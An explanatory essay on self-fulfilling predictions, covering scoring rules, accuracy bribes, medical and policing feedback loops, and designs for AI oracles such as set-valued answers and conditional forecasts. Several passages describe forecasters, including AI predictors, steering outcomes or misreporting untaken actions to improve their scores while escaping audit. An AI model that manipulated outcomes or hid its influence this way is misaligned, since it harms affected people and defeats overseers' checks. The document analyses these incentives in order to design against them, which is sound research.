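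The choice between the two standards makes no difference in Promotion, since both give 0.5. In Leap, the extreme credences are both score-optimal and stable. The standards conflict completely in Imps, in a way that requires more than one forecast. Emily can't influence whether the visible child is there, but she gets the best score by being as wrong about it as possible, because her error makes *other* events predictable. A newspaper scored on the sum of many forecasts could have the same incentive to print one plain falsehood.

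The size of the trade matters. With n children in the summerhouse, Emily's total penalty is

(1 − x)² + n(x/2)(1 − x/2).

With fewer than four children, a credence of 1 is best. With exactly four, every credence has a penalty of 1, and with more than four, taking the bribe is best. Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. Under the logarithmic rule, a credence of 0 in the visible child has an infinite penalty, but with ten children Emily's best credence is still only about 0.06. Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure of accuracy, one can construct a case in which taking a bribe gives a better score.

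The effect-counting theories also don't always select a self-fulfilling belief, even when several are available. Suppose Bob's confidence affects his chance of success in the same way that the newspaper's forecast affected the bank, so that credences of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each match the chance they bring about. Under both theories, he should instead be certain of success, because his chance is then 0.946 and his expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 at a credence of either 0.1 or 0.9.

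### Ratifiability

One way to resist the bribe is to require that a choice still look right after one has made it. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) informally describes a ratifiable act as one that is "optimal if chosen". Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea for Newcomb's problem, where an act is evidence about a state of the world that it can't change, as in the case of Bob's psychologist. The philosopher James Joyce has appealed to ratifiability in response to cases like Greaves's.

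Whether this helps depends on what Emily may treat as settled when she reconsiders. Suppose she has taken the bribe and asks whether a different credence would now be better. If she counts the effect that switching would have on the other children, she should keep her credence of 0. Konek and Levinstein show that adopting 0 has the lowest expected penalty whatever her present credence. So on this reading the bribe is ratifiable and the honest credence isn't.

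If Emily treats the children's response as settled, the result reverses. The bribe fails because a credence of 1 that the visible child is there would fit the facts better, and only the honest credences pass. But the test is then the same as stability, and the decision to hold the response fixed rules out the bribe. Ratifiability in this sense also doesn't single out one self-fulfilling belief. It permits every credence in Leap, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 in the version with three self-fulfilling credences.

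### Fitting the world or shaping it

Konek and Levinstein try to supply the missing reason for treating beliefs differently from ovens. They draw on Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on his list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her record, and she should correct it. On this view, an action succeeds by making the world match what we want, while a belief succeeds by matching the world and is no better for having made itself true.

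They therefore judge the *state* of having a credence separately from the *act* of adopting it. Taking the bribe is Emily's best act if she wants only accuracy, but this is a practical judgement. Building the Large Hadron Collider can also be judged by how much accuracy would result, and nobody is epistemically irrational for failing to build it. Epistemic rationality concerns the state, and a person is epistemically irrational if, taking the facts as they are, she prefers another credal state to her own, or ought to given her evidence.

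Under a strictly proper rule, anyone with coherent credences expects them to score better than any alternative. If Emily has credence 0 in the visible child and 1 in the others, she expects a penalty of zero, so she would see nothing to correct. Konek and Levinstein solve this problem by adding a principle called Deference to Chance. Emily's evidence includes what she believes, and she knows the chances given that evidence, so she must use those chances to estimate accuracy even where her own credences differ from them. This brings their standard into line with stability, since the known chances play the role of f(p). They admit that the principle isn't fully general, because it would give the wrong answer if a bribe rewarded false beliefs about the chances themselves.

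On Konek and Levinstein's account, only the honest credences are rational in Imps, and only a credence of 0.5 is rational in Promotion. Every credence is rational in Leap, and in the version with three accurate credences, all three are rational. The account doesn't rank the rational credences within a case. Konek and Levinstein accept this because they think epistemic rationality identifies credences that are bad to hold but doesn't guide choices about what to do.

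They also accept that sometimes no available belief is rational. In a variant of Promotion, the boss is certain to promote Alice if her credence that she will be promoted is below 0.5, and certain not to otherwise. Like the navigation service, this case has no self-fulfilling belief, so Alice is irrational whatever she thinks. To show that practical reason has the same problem, they describe two buttons that read a woman's preferences. If she prefers one button, that button pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, one pays $10 and the other pays nothing, so she always has reason to change her mind.

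The argument is persuasive about beliefs, but it is harder to apply to forecasts. Publishing a forecast is an act, and by Konek and Levinstein's standard, acts are good when they have good effects. Their view explains why a newspaper should believe 0.7 when the chance is 0.7, but not why it should print what it believes. A principal who wants honest forecasts therefore still has to give the forecaster a reason to make them.

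### Carr's dilemma

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, also thinks that the effects of a belief shouldn't count, but argues that ignoring them creates a serious problem for accuracy-first epistemologists. Her main example resembles Leap. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can do it. Suppose your earlier credence in success, conditional on this information, was 0.5. Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, requires you to adopt that conditional credence, so your new credence should be 0.5. If the effects count, maximizing expected accuracy instead requires a credence of 0 or 1.

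Epistemologists who take into account a belief's effects on its own truth can still say that rational belief aims at the truth, but they have to give up conditionalization. If they ignore these effects, they keep conditionalization but lose their explanation of why anyone should follow it, because the quantity they maximize is no longer the accuracy a person can expect from having a credence. Carr prefers to ignore the effects, but concludes that the resulting rules are "just so much uninterpreted formalism" until someone justifies them.

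Konek and Levinstein reply that beliefs should be accurate in the right way. A man could ensure that his partner loves her birthday present by buying socks and slipping her a pill that makes her want socks. It is better to choose a gift by paying attention to what she already wants, even though the gift may then match her wants less closely. The comparison captures what seems wrong with the bribe. Still, it wouldn't persuade someone who cared only about how closely the gift matched her wants, and Konek and Levinstein grant that a person who cares only about accuracy should take the bribe if she can.

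When several beliefs would come true, conditionalization selects one, but which one depends on what the person thought beforehand. Someone with an earlier conditional credence of 0.8 in the handstand would end up at 0.8 and be equally accurate. Conditionalization always leads to an accurate credence in this example because every credence comes true, but it can lead to an inaccurate one when only some do. Suppose Bob, in the version of Leap with three accurate credences, is evenly split on whether he will end up at 0.1 or 0.9. His credence in success is then 0.5, but his actual chance is 0.476.

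### Caie on counting the effects

Michael Caie is more willing to count the effects and accept the strange results. In 2013 he argued that it can be rational to have credences that violate the laws of probability. The example of the boss with the cutoff shows how. Alice's best coherent credences are 0.5 that she will be promoted and 0.5 that she won't, with a total penalty of 0.5. But if her credence in being promoted is 0.5, she certainly won't be, so she could raise her other credence to 1 and halve the penalty to 0.25. Her credences would then add up to 1.5. Carr takes examples like this to show that rationality doesn't consist in maximizing accuracy with the effects counted.

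Caie, in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, doesn't think that bribes or incoherent credences settle the matter. He compares them with the counterintuitive verdicts of consequentialist ethics, which might be counterexamples or might be discoveries. Some philosophers defend taking the bribes. *Counterfactualism Handout*, an undated set of notes, answers the objection from bribes on behalf of a norm closely related to epistemic consequentialism. It also relates that norm to Barnett's 2023 proposal that one may assert what would be sufficiently likely to be true if one asserted it. Assertion is closer to publishing a forecast than belief is. By Barnett's standard, a newspaper could say that a bank will fail if saying so would make the failure likely enough.

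Caie himself objects that expected accuracy is often undefined. To calculate it, a person needs probabilities for the ways in which the accuracy of her beliefs might depend on her having them. Many people lack the concepts to consider all of these possibilities. Unless they are certain that one of the possibilities they can consider is true, some of their options have no expected accuracy. Caie argues that the theory then has to permit every credal state, forbid every one, or treat them all as beyond assessment, even where some beliefs are plainly more reasonable than others.

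How the consequentialist rule applies to self-fulfilling beliefs depends on how much the person knows. If Bob knows exactly how confidence affects his jump, the rule requires him to adopt a credence with the lowest expected penalty. In Leap, 0 and 1 tie, so either is permitted. If he can't conceive of some of the ways his confidence might matter, the rule may no longer favor any of his options over another. The forecasters in Oesterheld and colleagues' theorems avoid this problem only because they know f.

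## Choosing among several self-fulfilling predictions

A newspaper that knows how depositors will react, and that insists on printing an accurate forecast, still has to choose among 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Its expected penalty under the quadratic rule gives it little help:

| Announced probability | Resulting probability of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
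| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected penalty. If the newspaper minimizes its expected penalty without requiring the forecast to be accurate, it prints 1, which makes a run 94.6% likely. The best low forecast is about 0.03, but its expected penalty is higher. The result is similar under the logarithmic rule, where the best forecast is about 0.973 and makes a run 93.7% likely.

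This result comes from a small asymmetry in the depositors' reactions. Announcing 1 leaves the bank a 5.4% chance of survival, but no announcement can push the chance of a run below about 8%. The newspaper can therefore bring a run closer to certainty than it can bring survival. If the same reaction function described the bank's survival instead, the newspaper would still print 1, which would probably save the bank. The expected penalty depends only on the announcement and the probability that results from it, so the depositors' losses don't affect the newspaper's choice.

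The forecast of 0.6 does worst because the expected score of an accurate forecast is G(p), and G is strictly convex. A strictly convex curve lies below the straight line between any two of its points, so a self-fulfilling prediction that lies between two others always scores worse than at least one of them. Here the forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected penalty of 0.09, while 0.6 has a penalty of 0.24. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, a self-fulfilling prediction that is a weighted average of others can't have the best score among them.

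For a single probability, this means that the best-scoring accurate forecast is always the lowest or the highest one. Under the quadratic rule, the one further from 0.5 scores better, so 0.9 would beat 0.2, with expected penalties of 0.09 and 0.16. Under the exponential rule, the highest always scores best.

### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Medical forecasts can be self-fulfilling, like the forecast of a bank run, because doctors use them to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. Researchers use the centre's old records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating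 them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

A hypothetical example shows why the centre might not notice. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without. The centre used to treat everyone, so the model predicts a survival probability of 0.7 for the slow-growing group and 0.4 for the fast-growing group. The centre now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 0.5, so survival in the fast-growing group falls from 40% to 20%.

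Researchers often judge such models by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher number than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the centre has widened the gap between the two groups.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this doesn't depend on an unusual model. They assume that the centre treated either everyone or no one before deployment, that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment doesn't reduce survival in either group, and the centre treats the patients with the better forecast, the AUC can't fall after deployment, however well the model performed on the old records. If the centre had previously treated no one, a rise would be good news, because some patients would have gained a useful treatment.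 A hospital therefore can't tell from the AUC alone whether the model has helped.

This is a looser sense of "self-fulfilling" than f(p) = p. The model still predicts 0.4 for patients of whom only 20% now survive, and the centre would discover the error if it compared predictions with survival rates. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model whose predictions match survival rates both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because deploying it did not change outcomes.

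Checking accuracy only after deployment offers less protection. If the researchers retrain the model on the new records, it will predict 0.2 for fast-growing tumours, and it will be right for as long as the centre withholds radiotherapy. If the centre had set its threshold at 0.3 instead of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 would both be self-fulfilling for these patients, since a forecast of 0.4 would get them treated and 0.2 would not. The quadratic penalties for these forecasts are 0.16 and 0.24. A forecaster who wanted the best score would announce 0.2, because deaths are easier to predict when these patients go untreated, and twenty more patients in every hundred would die within six months.

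King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, call mistakes of this sort "errors without error signals". In their example, a software bug makes a city's forecasts of crime hotspots essentially random. One police captain sends extra patrols to the predicted hotspots. The officers record more crime there, which makes the forecasts come true, so she has no reason to investigate. A second captain changes which officers patrol the hotspots but not how many, and after a month she notices that the forecasts don't match the records. A third sends officers away from the hotspots and also finds that the forecasts fail.

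She may then trust the forecasts more. If the data scientists add her records to their training data, later forecasts will also reflect where she sent her patrols. A good track record can thus come from influence instead of knowledge, even when people check it diligently.

This can happen even when nobody is confused. King and Mertens also describe doctors who withdraw life support from a patient in a coma after a test indicates a poor outcome. The doctors know that the patient will die as a result, and they want to spare the patient something worse. Still, the death doesn't show whether the test was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that such cases prevent doctors from learning even if the patient would have died anyway, and so counts them as self-fulfilling too.

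The loss of information can last for years. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies patients ECMO (treatment with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) if their predicted survival is below 10%. If the technology improves, a hospital that applies the rule rigidly won't find out that these patients could now benefit. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from. Where it is ethical, a controlled study in which doctors ignore the forecast for some patients would be more informative. Likewise, if the newspaper has always printed 0.9, its records contain no evidence that 0.1 would also have been accurate.

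### When the system samples its forecasts

A system can also end up with one self-fulfilling prediction without comparing it with the others. In 2019, the AI researcher Abram Demski published a story about the Predict-O-Matic, a prediction machine whose answers affect the world. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that such a machine wouldn't look for self-fulfilling predictions by default. In his view, it would treat itself as one more object in the world and wouldn't have access to its own answer while working it out. He offered $100 to the first person who could clearly explain what might still go wrong.

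Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, answered in a comment on Maxwell's post with a simple model in which the machine samples an outcome from its beliefs and announces that outcome instead of a probability. If someone wants a prediction of the next president's inauguration speech, a list of probabilities for every possible speech would be far too long to use, and the single most likely speech may be very atypical.

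Kosoy's model has two outcomes, A and B. If the machine announces A, A happens with probability 0.99, and if it announces B, B is certain. The machine's calculations ignore this effect. It assumes that A has the same fixed probability in every round and estimates that probability from past outcomes by Bayes' rule. She argues that it will end up announcing B every time, as long as its prior doesn't rule out any range of probabilities.

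To see why, let a be the probability that the machine announces A. A then happens with probability 0.99a, so whenever a is above 0, A happens slightly less often than the machine predicts. Its estimate drifts down, it announces A less often, and A becomes rarer still. The only self-fulfilling value of a is 0. The machine has no goals and no model of its own influence, but it would settle on B even if B were a disaster, because announcing B brings about B slightly more reliably than announcing A brings about A.

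Kosoy's claim concerns the long run, which may be very long. If the machine gives equal weight to all past rounds, its average estimate after N rounds shrinks in proportion to N^(−0.01), so halving the estimate takes about 10³⁰ times as many rounds. (A machine that retrained only on a large batch of recent outcomes would need about 69 retrainings.) Over any realistic period, early luck would matter more than the 1% difference between the announcements. If A were also certain whenever the machine announced it, every value of a would be self-fulfilling, and a machine that began with all values equally likely would settle on one at random.

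Sampling also makes the machine's influence harder to detect. With a = 0.5, the machine expects A half the time, and A happens in 49.5% of rounds, so its beliefs look almost perfectly accurate. An uninvolved observer would estimate about the same probability from the outcomes alone, but anyone who has heard the announcement knows the outcome almost for certain. An auditor has to sort the outcomes by announcement to see that the machine is causing them.

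Kosoy adds a more speculative worry that some of the hypotheses a powerful predictor considers might themselves describe agents with goals. Such an agent could predict accurately until the predictor gave its hypothesis more weight, then make a prediction designed to serve its own ends. A false prediction would reduce that weight, though perhaps too late, while a self-fulfilling one would increase it. Learning from outcomes therefore doesn't protect against an agent that steers events only through accurate forecasts.

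Demski commented that a system which explicitly solves for self-fulfilling predictions gives someone "handles" for influencing the world, so its designers have to decide how it will pick one, even if at random. A system that doesn't solve for them may still converge to one, as Kosoy's does, so one can be selected even if the designers don't specify how.

### Rules fixed in advance

One response is to write down the rule for choosing before anyone asks a question. The most obvious rule is to announce the self-fulfilling prediction that does the least harm. In the bank example, the newspaper would print 0.1. Heitzig reports that Bengio and colleagues (2026) include a version of this rule among the auditable criteria in their Scientist AI design.

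The principal could also subtract a fine from the newspaper's score whenever a run happens. Because the fine doesn't depend on the forecast, the quadratic rule stays strictly proper for events that forecasts can't affect. Any fine breaks the tie among the accurate forecasts in favour of 0.1. A fine of 0.03 is enough to stop the newspaper from printing 1, but it would then print about 0.03, when the true probability is 0.082. Choosing the least harmful of the accurate forecasts avoids this inaccuracy.

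In a post on the AI Alignment Forum about how oracles generalise, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein object to asking an oracle for the better of several valid predictions. If a trusted oracle can make share prices rise or fall by predicting either, it would have to know which outcome is better for humanity. People had hoped to avoid specifying such values by building an oracle instead of a system that acts.

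The objection is serious, but it is weaker in some cases than in others. A system that may choose only between 0.1 and 0.9 has much less power than one that can take any action to prevent bank runs, and most people would agree about which forecast it should print. Agreement would be harder if the bank were already insolvent. A run might then save depositors from larger losses later, and the system would have to weigh the harm from the run against those losses. The rule also relies on the system's own predictions of harm. A system with the goal of causing a run could exaggerate the harm that would follow from printing 0.1, and once it had printed 0.9, nobody could check what would have happened after 0.1.

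A rule about harm also requires someone to define harm. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that systems which shape outcomes place new responsibilities on developers, deployers, regulators and policymakers. The quadratic rule also chooses an outcome, but on grounds that would be hard to defend publicly. A rule about harm makes the choice explicit, so people can debate it.

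Another rule chooses a prediction without using values. The forecaster starts from the baseline, the probability of the event if the forecaster gives no answer. It then privately works through repeated retraining and publishes only the number at which the process settles.

In the bank example, the rule selects 0.1 for baselines below 0.6 and 0.9 for those above. It doesn't always select the nearest prediction, since a baseline of 0.55 leads to 0.1 despite being closer to 0.9. If everyone agrees on the baseline and on how people react, the rule leaves the forecaster no discretion. But it would also require publishing 0.9 for a shaky bank with a baseline of 0.61, which would raise the risk from 61% to 90%.

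### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes that the oracle should instead report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that depends only on which sets contain which others. In his example of the founder and her startup, where 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are self-fulfilling, the baseline is 0.4. The quadratic rule doesn't help her oracle choose, because 0.1 and 0.9 tie again. The dishonest forecasts 0 and 1 also tie, each with a penalty of 0.05.

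Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle announces the set C. When C has one member, f is the ordinary reaction function. When C is empty, which represents the oracle declining to answer, f(C) is the baseline.

A natural first requirement is that f(C) be a member of C, so that the answer contains the probability it brings about. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement and neither contains the other, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The whole range from 0 to 1 also meets it but gives the founder no information.

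Heitzig's stronger requirement considers what people may do with the answer. Someone who hears that the probability is in C might reasonably narrow it down to a smaller set and act on that. He therefore asks that C consist of exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on some part of it:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

This ensures that nobody can make the answer wrong by acting on part of it, and that every probability in the answer could come about in this way.

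The right-hand side defines an operator F, which takes a set C and returns every probability that could result from acting on part of C. An acceptable answer is a fixed point of F, meaning a set with F(C) = C. In the startup example, the oracle can search for one by applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set:

1. The only subset of the empty set is the empty set itself, so F returns the baseline, {0.4}.
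2. The subsets of {0.4} are the empty set and {0.4}. Announcing 0.4 makes the startup succeed with probability 0.31, so F returns {0.31, 0.4}.
3. This set has four subsets. Announcing 0.31 alone gives 0.23, and announcing both numbers gives 0.27. F therefore returns {0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.4}.

No step removes a number. Every subset of a set is also a subset of any larger set that contains it, so adding numbers to F's input never removes any from its output. By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, any operator with this property has a least fixed point, which is a set that satisfies F(C) = C and is contained in every other set that does. The oracle reports this set. Every fixed point contains the baseline, because the empty set is a subset of every set, so the report is never empty.

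Unlike Brouwer's theorem, the Knaster-Tarski theorem gives one answer and doesn't need continuity. Heitzig uses continuity only to show that the steps above approach the answer, and for this he must also include the limits that the numbers approach. If forecasts have no influence, the answer is the single correct probability. The answer covers the whole range from 0 to 1 only if every fixed point does.

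The method can also answer questions that have no single accurate forecast. For example, the navigation service described earlier makes a jam 10% likely if the announced probability is at least 0.5 and 70% likely otherwise, so any single announcement would be wrong. Suppose that the service also acts on the midpoint of any set it receives, and that jams have probability 0.7 if it receives no forecast. The oracle's answer is then {0.1, 0.7}. The resulting probability is in this set whether the service acts on 0.1 (which gives 0.7), on 0.7 (which gives 0.1), or on both (which gives 0.7, because their midpoint is 0.4).

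### From the baseline to an equilibrium

Heitzig assumes that the founder reacts to the middle of the range she hears and that a wide range unsettles her, which pulls the chance of success back towards 0.4. The answer she gets, the least fixed point, then contains every number from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some isolated numbers up to 0.4. It includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9.

He suggests allowing only intervals, which are easier to report and compute. His main theorem for this case has two conditions. First, raising a single announced probability must never lower the resulting probability or make it jump. Second, announcing a range must never lead to a result outside those that the individual numbers in it would produce. The answer is then the interval between the baseline and the equilibrium that repeated forecasting would reach from the baseline.

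The proof follows the endpoints. Let g be the reaction to single probabilities and a the baseline. Under these conditions, the interval version of F turns an interval from s to t into one that runs from the smaller of a and g(s) to the larger of a and g(t). For the founder, the upper end stays at 0.4 while the lower end falls from 0.4 to 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.12, and finally approaches 0.1. The sequence never turns back, because g preserves the order of any two numbers. It also can't cross another self-fulfilling prediction on the way. (The founder's dislike of wide ranges actually breaks the second condition, but the interval is the same here.)

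So the oracle tells her that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.4. Heitzig defends leaving out 0.8 and 0.9 by arguing that nobody who honestly started from 0.4 would reach them. The founder might disagree, since a confident forecast could have made her company succeed and the answer omits that possibility.

For people who share that complaint, Heitzig offers an "even-handed" version. It is the smallest acceptable set that contains the baseline and every self-fulfilling prediction. The founder's possible answers are:

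| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| Smallest acceptable set | 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated numbers up to 0.40 |
| Smallest acceptable interval | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Smallest acceptable set with every self-fulfilling prediction | 0.10 to 0.90 |

### What a set-valued answer costs

Once the designers have chosen one of these rules, the oracle can't choose among forecasts, so it can't favour the one that is easiest to get right or the one that serves some hidden goal. The rules also treat success and failure alike, since swapping the two would turn each probability p in the answer into 1 − p. A scoring rule that picks a single number from 0.1 and 0.9 can't treat them alike, because either choice favours one outcome.

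The drawback is that the answer may be of little use. If the oracle announces the range from 0.10 to 0.90, the startup succeeds with probability 0.41, almost the same as if the founder had never asked, so the even-handed answer avoids steering largely because it has no effect. A narrower range has more effect, but that effect depends on how people interpret it. A depositor who hears that the risk of a run is between 0.1 and 0.5 may act on 0.5 out of caution. The audience then makes the choice that the oracle left open, perhaps without knowing it.

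The designers' choice of rule also determines whether the founder hears an upper limit of 0.4 or 0.9, and Heitzig leaves open which rule is better. Restricting answers to intervals weakens the guarantee too, since an interval can contain numbers that no interpretation of the interval would bring about. Designers who choose the rule before they know the question can't easily use it to favour a particular company, but they can still favour cautious answers over ambitious ones.

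Everything except the even-handed rule depends heavily on the baseline. If depositors' reactions to ranges meet Heitzig's second condition, a bank with a baseline of 0.59 gets an answer of 0.1 to 0.59, and a bank with a baseline of 0.61 gets 0.61 to 0.9. A difference of two percentage points in the baseline therefore determines whether the answer includes probable survival. The baseline is also hard to define, because an oracle that people usually consult conveys information even by declining to answer. Depositors who hear that the newspaper has withheld its forecast may well withdraw their money.

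The hardest problem is estimating how people would react to answers the oracle never gives. If it rounds probabilities to the nearest hundredth, it can announce 5,151 different intervals, counting single numbers, but only the reaction to the announced one can be observed. The interval theorem means that only reactions to single numbers between the baseline and the equilibrium are needed, but the oracle doesn't announce most of those on their own either. Heitzig lists how to estimate these reactions as an open question.

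He proposes using two separate components. A neural network predicts what would follow from each possible answer, and it is trained only for accuracy. A search program then uses those predictions to find the least fixed point. The network's training does not depend on which answer the search selects, which removes an obvious incentive for the network to distort its predictions. Developers can also use an ordinary scoring rule, because the network predicts single probabilities even though the oracle reports a set.

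But the developers can score the network only on answers that the oracle has given. Suppose the bank's baseline is 0.58 and the network estimates it at 0.62, whether by accident or because training has left it with some preference. The oracle then announces a range of 0.62 to 0.9 instead of 0.1 to 0.58. If depositors act on any number in that range, the probability of a run is at least 0.62, as the oracle said. The bank will probably fail, and the developers will have no reason to suspect from the outcome that the network's estimate was wrong.

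## Predictions conditional on what the listener does

Heitzig's oracle has to estimate how people would react to answers it never gives. A forecaster can sometimes avoid this by making a conditional prediction, which says what would follow from each action the listener might take and leaves the choice to the listener. For example, climate scientists project global temperatures under several scenarios of air pollution.

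Boeken and colleagues show the advantage with a simplified example of an epidemic. Officials order social distancing if the announced probability of a large outbreak is above 0.5. A large outbreak is certain without distancing and never happens with it. No single probability can be right, because announcing 0.5 or less leads to a large outbreak and announcing anything higher prevents one. But a forecaster can correctly announce that there will be a large outbreak without distancing and none with it. The officials then order distancing, and the forecast stays correct because announcing it doesn't change the effect of distancing.

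Boeken and colleagues call an outcome forecast-invariant, given the action, if its probability after each action is the same whatever the forecaster announces. Those probabilities are then the only correct conditional prediction. Unlike the newspaper in the bank example, the forecaster therefore doesn't have to choose among several self-fulfilling predictions.

Their Theorem 1 applies when the principal knows the causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects, but not the strength of the effects. A correct conditional prediction is then certain to exist if and only if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action. If there is another path, there are always possible effects along it that make every forecast wrong. The proof constructs such effects using two possible distributions for the outcome. The second occurs unless the forecaster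 announces it for some action, in which case the first occurs.

The theorem is about what the graph guarantees, so a correct prediction may still exist when there is a second path, just as a single forecast can be self-fulfilling if people's reactions are continuous. The principal would then have to look for fixed points again.

### Other channels of influence

Suppose the public also reads the epidemic forecast. If the predicted probability of an outbreak without a distancing order is high, people stay home voluntarily and the outbreak never comes. If it is low, they go out and spread the disease. The forecast for "no order" now has the same problem as the single forecast.

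The forecaster could condition on the public's behaviour as well as the order, since Theorem 1 allows the "action" to be a set of variables. This restores forecast-invariance, but the officials can't choose how the public behaves, so they would still have to guess which forecast applied. In the extreme case of the bank run, a newspaper could accurately report how likely the bank is to fail for each number of withdrawals. But no depositor controls that number, and each depositor wants to know what the others will do.

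A hidden common cause of the action and the outcome also breaks forecast-invariance. Suppose half of all disease waves are severe and, with distancing, large outbreaks follow 40% of severe waves and 10% of mild ones. Officials who hear an alarming forecast order distancing in every wave, so large outbreaks follow 25% of their orders. Officials who hear a reassuring forecast order distancing only when their own hospital data show a severe wave, so large outbreaks follow 40% of their orders. The correct probability of a large outbreak given distancing therefore depends on the forecast, even though distancing works equally well in both cases. A forecaster who can see the hospital data can solve this by making separate predictions for severe and mild waves.

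Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. As an alternative, they mention predicting only a short time ahead, before new policies could have much effect, as Covid-19 forecasters in Germany and Poland did.

### Lying about the action nobody takes

Even when forecast-invariance holds, the forecaster may not announce the correct prediction. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who first analysed the problem formally in 2010. Suppose a company can launch one of two products. The first would succeed with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. The company launches whichever product is forecast to have the higher chance of success, and uses the quadratic rule to score only the forecast for that product.

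If the forecaster is honest, the company launches the first product, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster lies by announcing a 0.2 chance of success for the first product and 0.25 for the second, the company launches the second, which halves its chance of success. The forecaster's expected score rises to about −0.19, because a product that usually fails is easier to predict than one that fails half the time.

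The company never launches the first product, so it never finds out that 0.2 was too low. It can check only the forecast for the second product, 0.25, which is exactly right. Boeken and colleagues call this prediction observationally correct because it is right for every action the listener might take after hearing it. It isn't counterfactually correct, which would require it to be right for the other actions too.

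A single forecast can at least leave evidence of this kind of steering. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without this care and 20% with it. If the forecaster must give one number, 70% scores best. The patients then get no extra care and 90% of them die, so anyone who compares the forecasts with the records will find an error of 20 percentage points.

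If the unit asks for conditional predictions, the forecaster does best by announcing a 90% risk without extra care and a slightly higher risk with it. The unit again withholds the care and 90% of the patients die, but this time the forecast for untreated patients matches the records. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.09, compared with 0.16 for an honest prediction that would have saved most of the patients. Asking for conditional predictions therefore removes the error that an auditor could have found, but the forecaster still has an incentive to steer the unit's decision.

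Forecasters can also have motives other than predictability for such lies. In a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, traders take turns revising a public forecast for each action. The principal acts on the final forecasts and pays each trader for improving the forecast for the chosen action. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only 1/3.

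If this trader is honest, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the trader instead claims that wind has no chance of a profit and gives an honest forecast for solar, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment. The trader then expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

### Why ordinary scoring rules fail

Suppose a listener always takes the action with the best forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, both leads this listener to the best action and gives the forecaster a strict incentive to be honest about that action. The problem in the product example is therefore not specific to the quadratic rule.

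For rules that score only the chosen action, the two products show why. A symmetric rule gives honest forecasts of 0.25 and 0.75 the same expected score. G, the expected score of an honest forecast, is strictly convex, so it is lower at 0.5, halfway between them. So under every symmetric, strictly proper rule of this kind, the forecaster would rather the company launch a product with a 25% chance of success than one with a 50% chance.

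The result depends on the rule being symmetric. For decisions with one good and one bad outcome, Othman and Sandholm found asymmetric rules that do lead to the best action and an honest forecast for it. A symmetric rule is attractive because, as Hudson points out, the principal doesn't have to say which outcomes are better.

Boeken and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers listeners who may respond to forecasts in other ways. They prove that no scoring rule that compares the outcome with the forecast for the action taken makes correct prediction optimal for all such listeners, even if forecast-invariance holds and the principal asks only for observational correctness. The theorem assumes that a slightly wrong forecast of an easy-to-predict outcome can sometimes score better than a perfect forecast of a hard-to-predict one, as it can under the quadratic rule.

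The proof uses this assumption to construct a listener who takes the action with the easy outcome only if the forecaster gives that particular wrong forecast for it, and otherwise takes the action with the hard outcome. An honest forecaster therefore scores lower than one who gives the wrong forecast. The wrong forecast is about the action that the listener takes, so it isn't even observationally correct.

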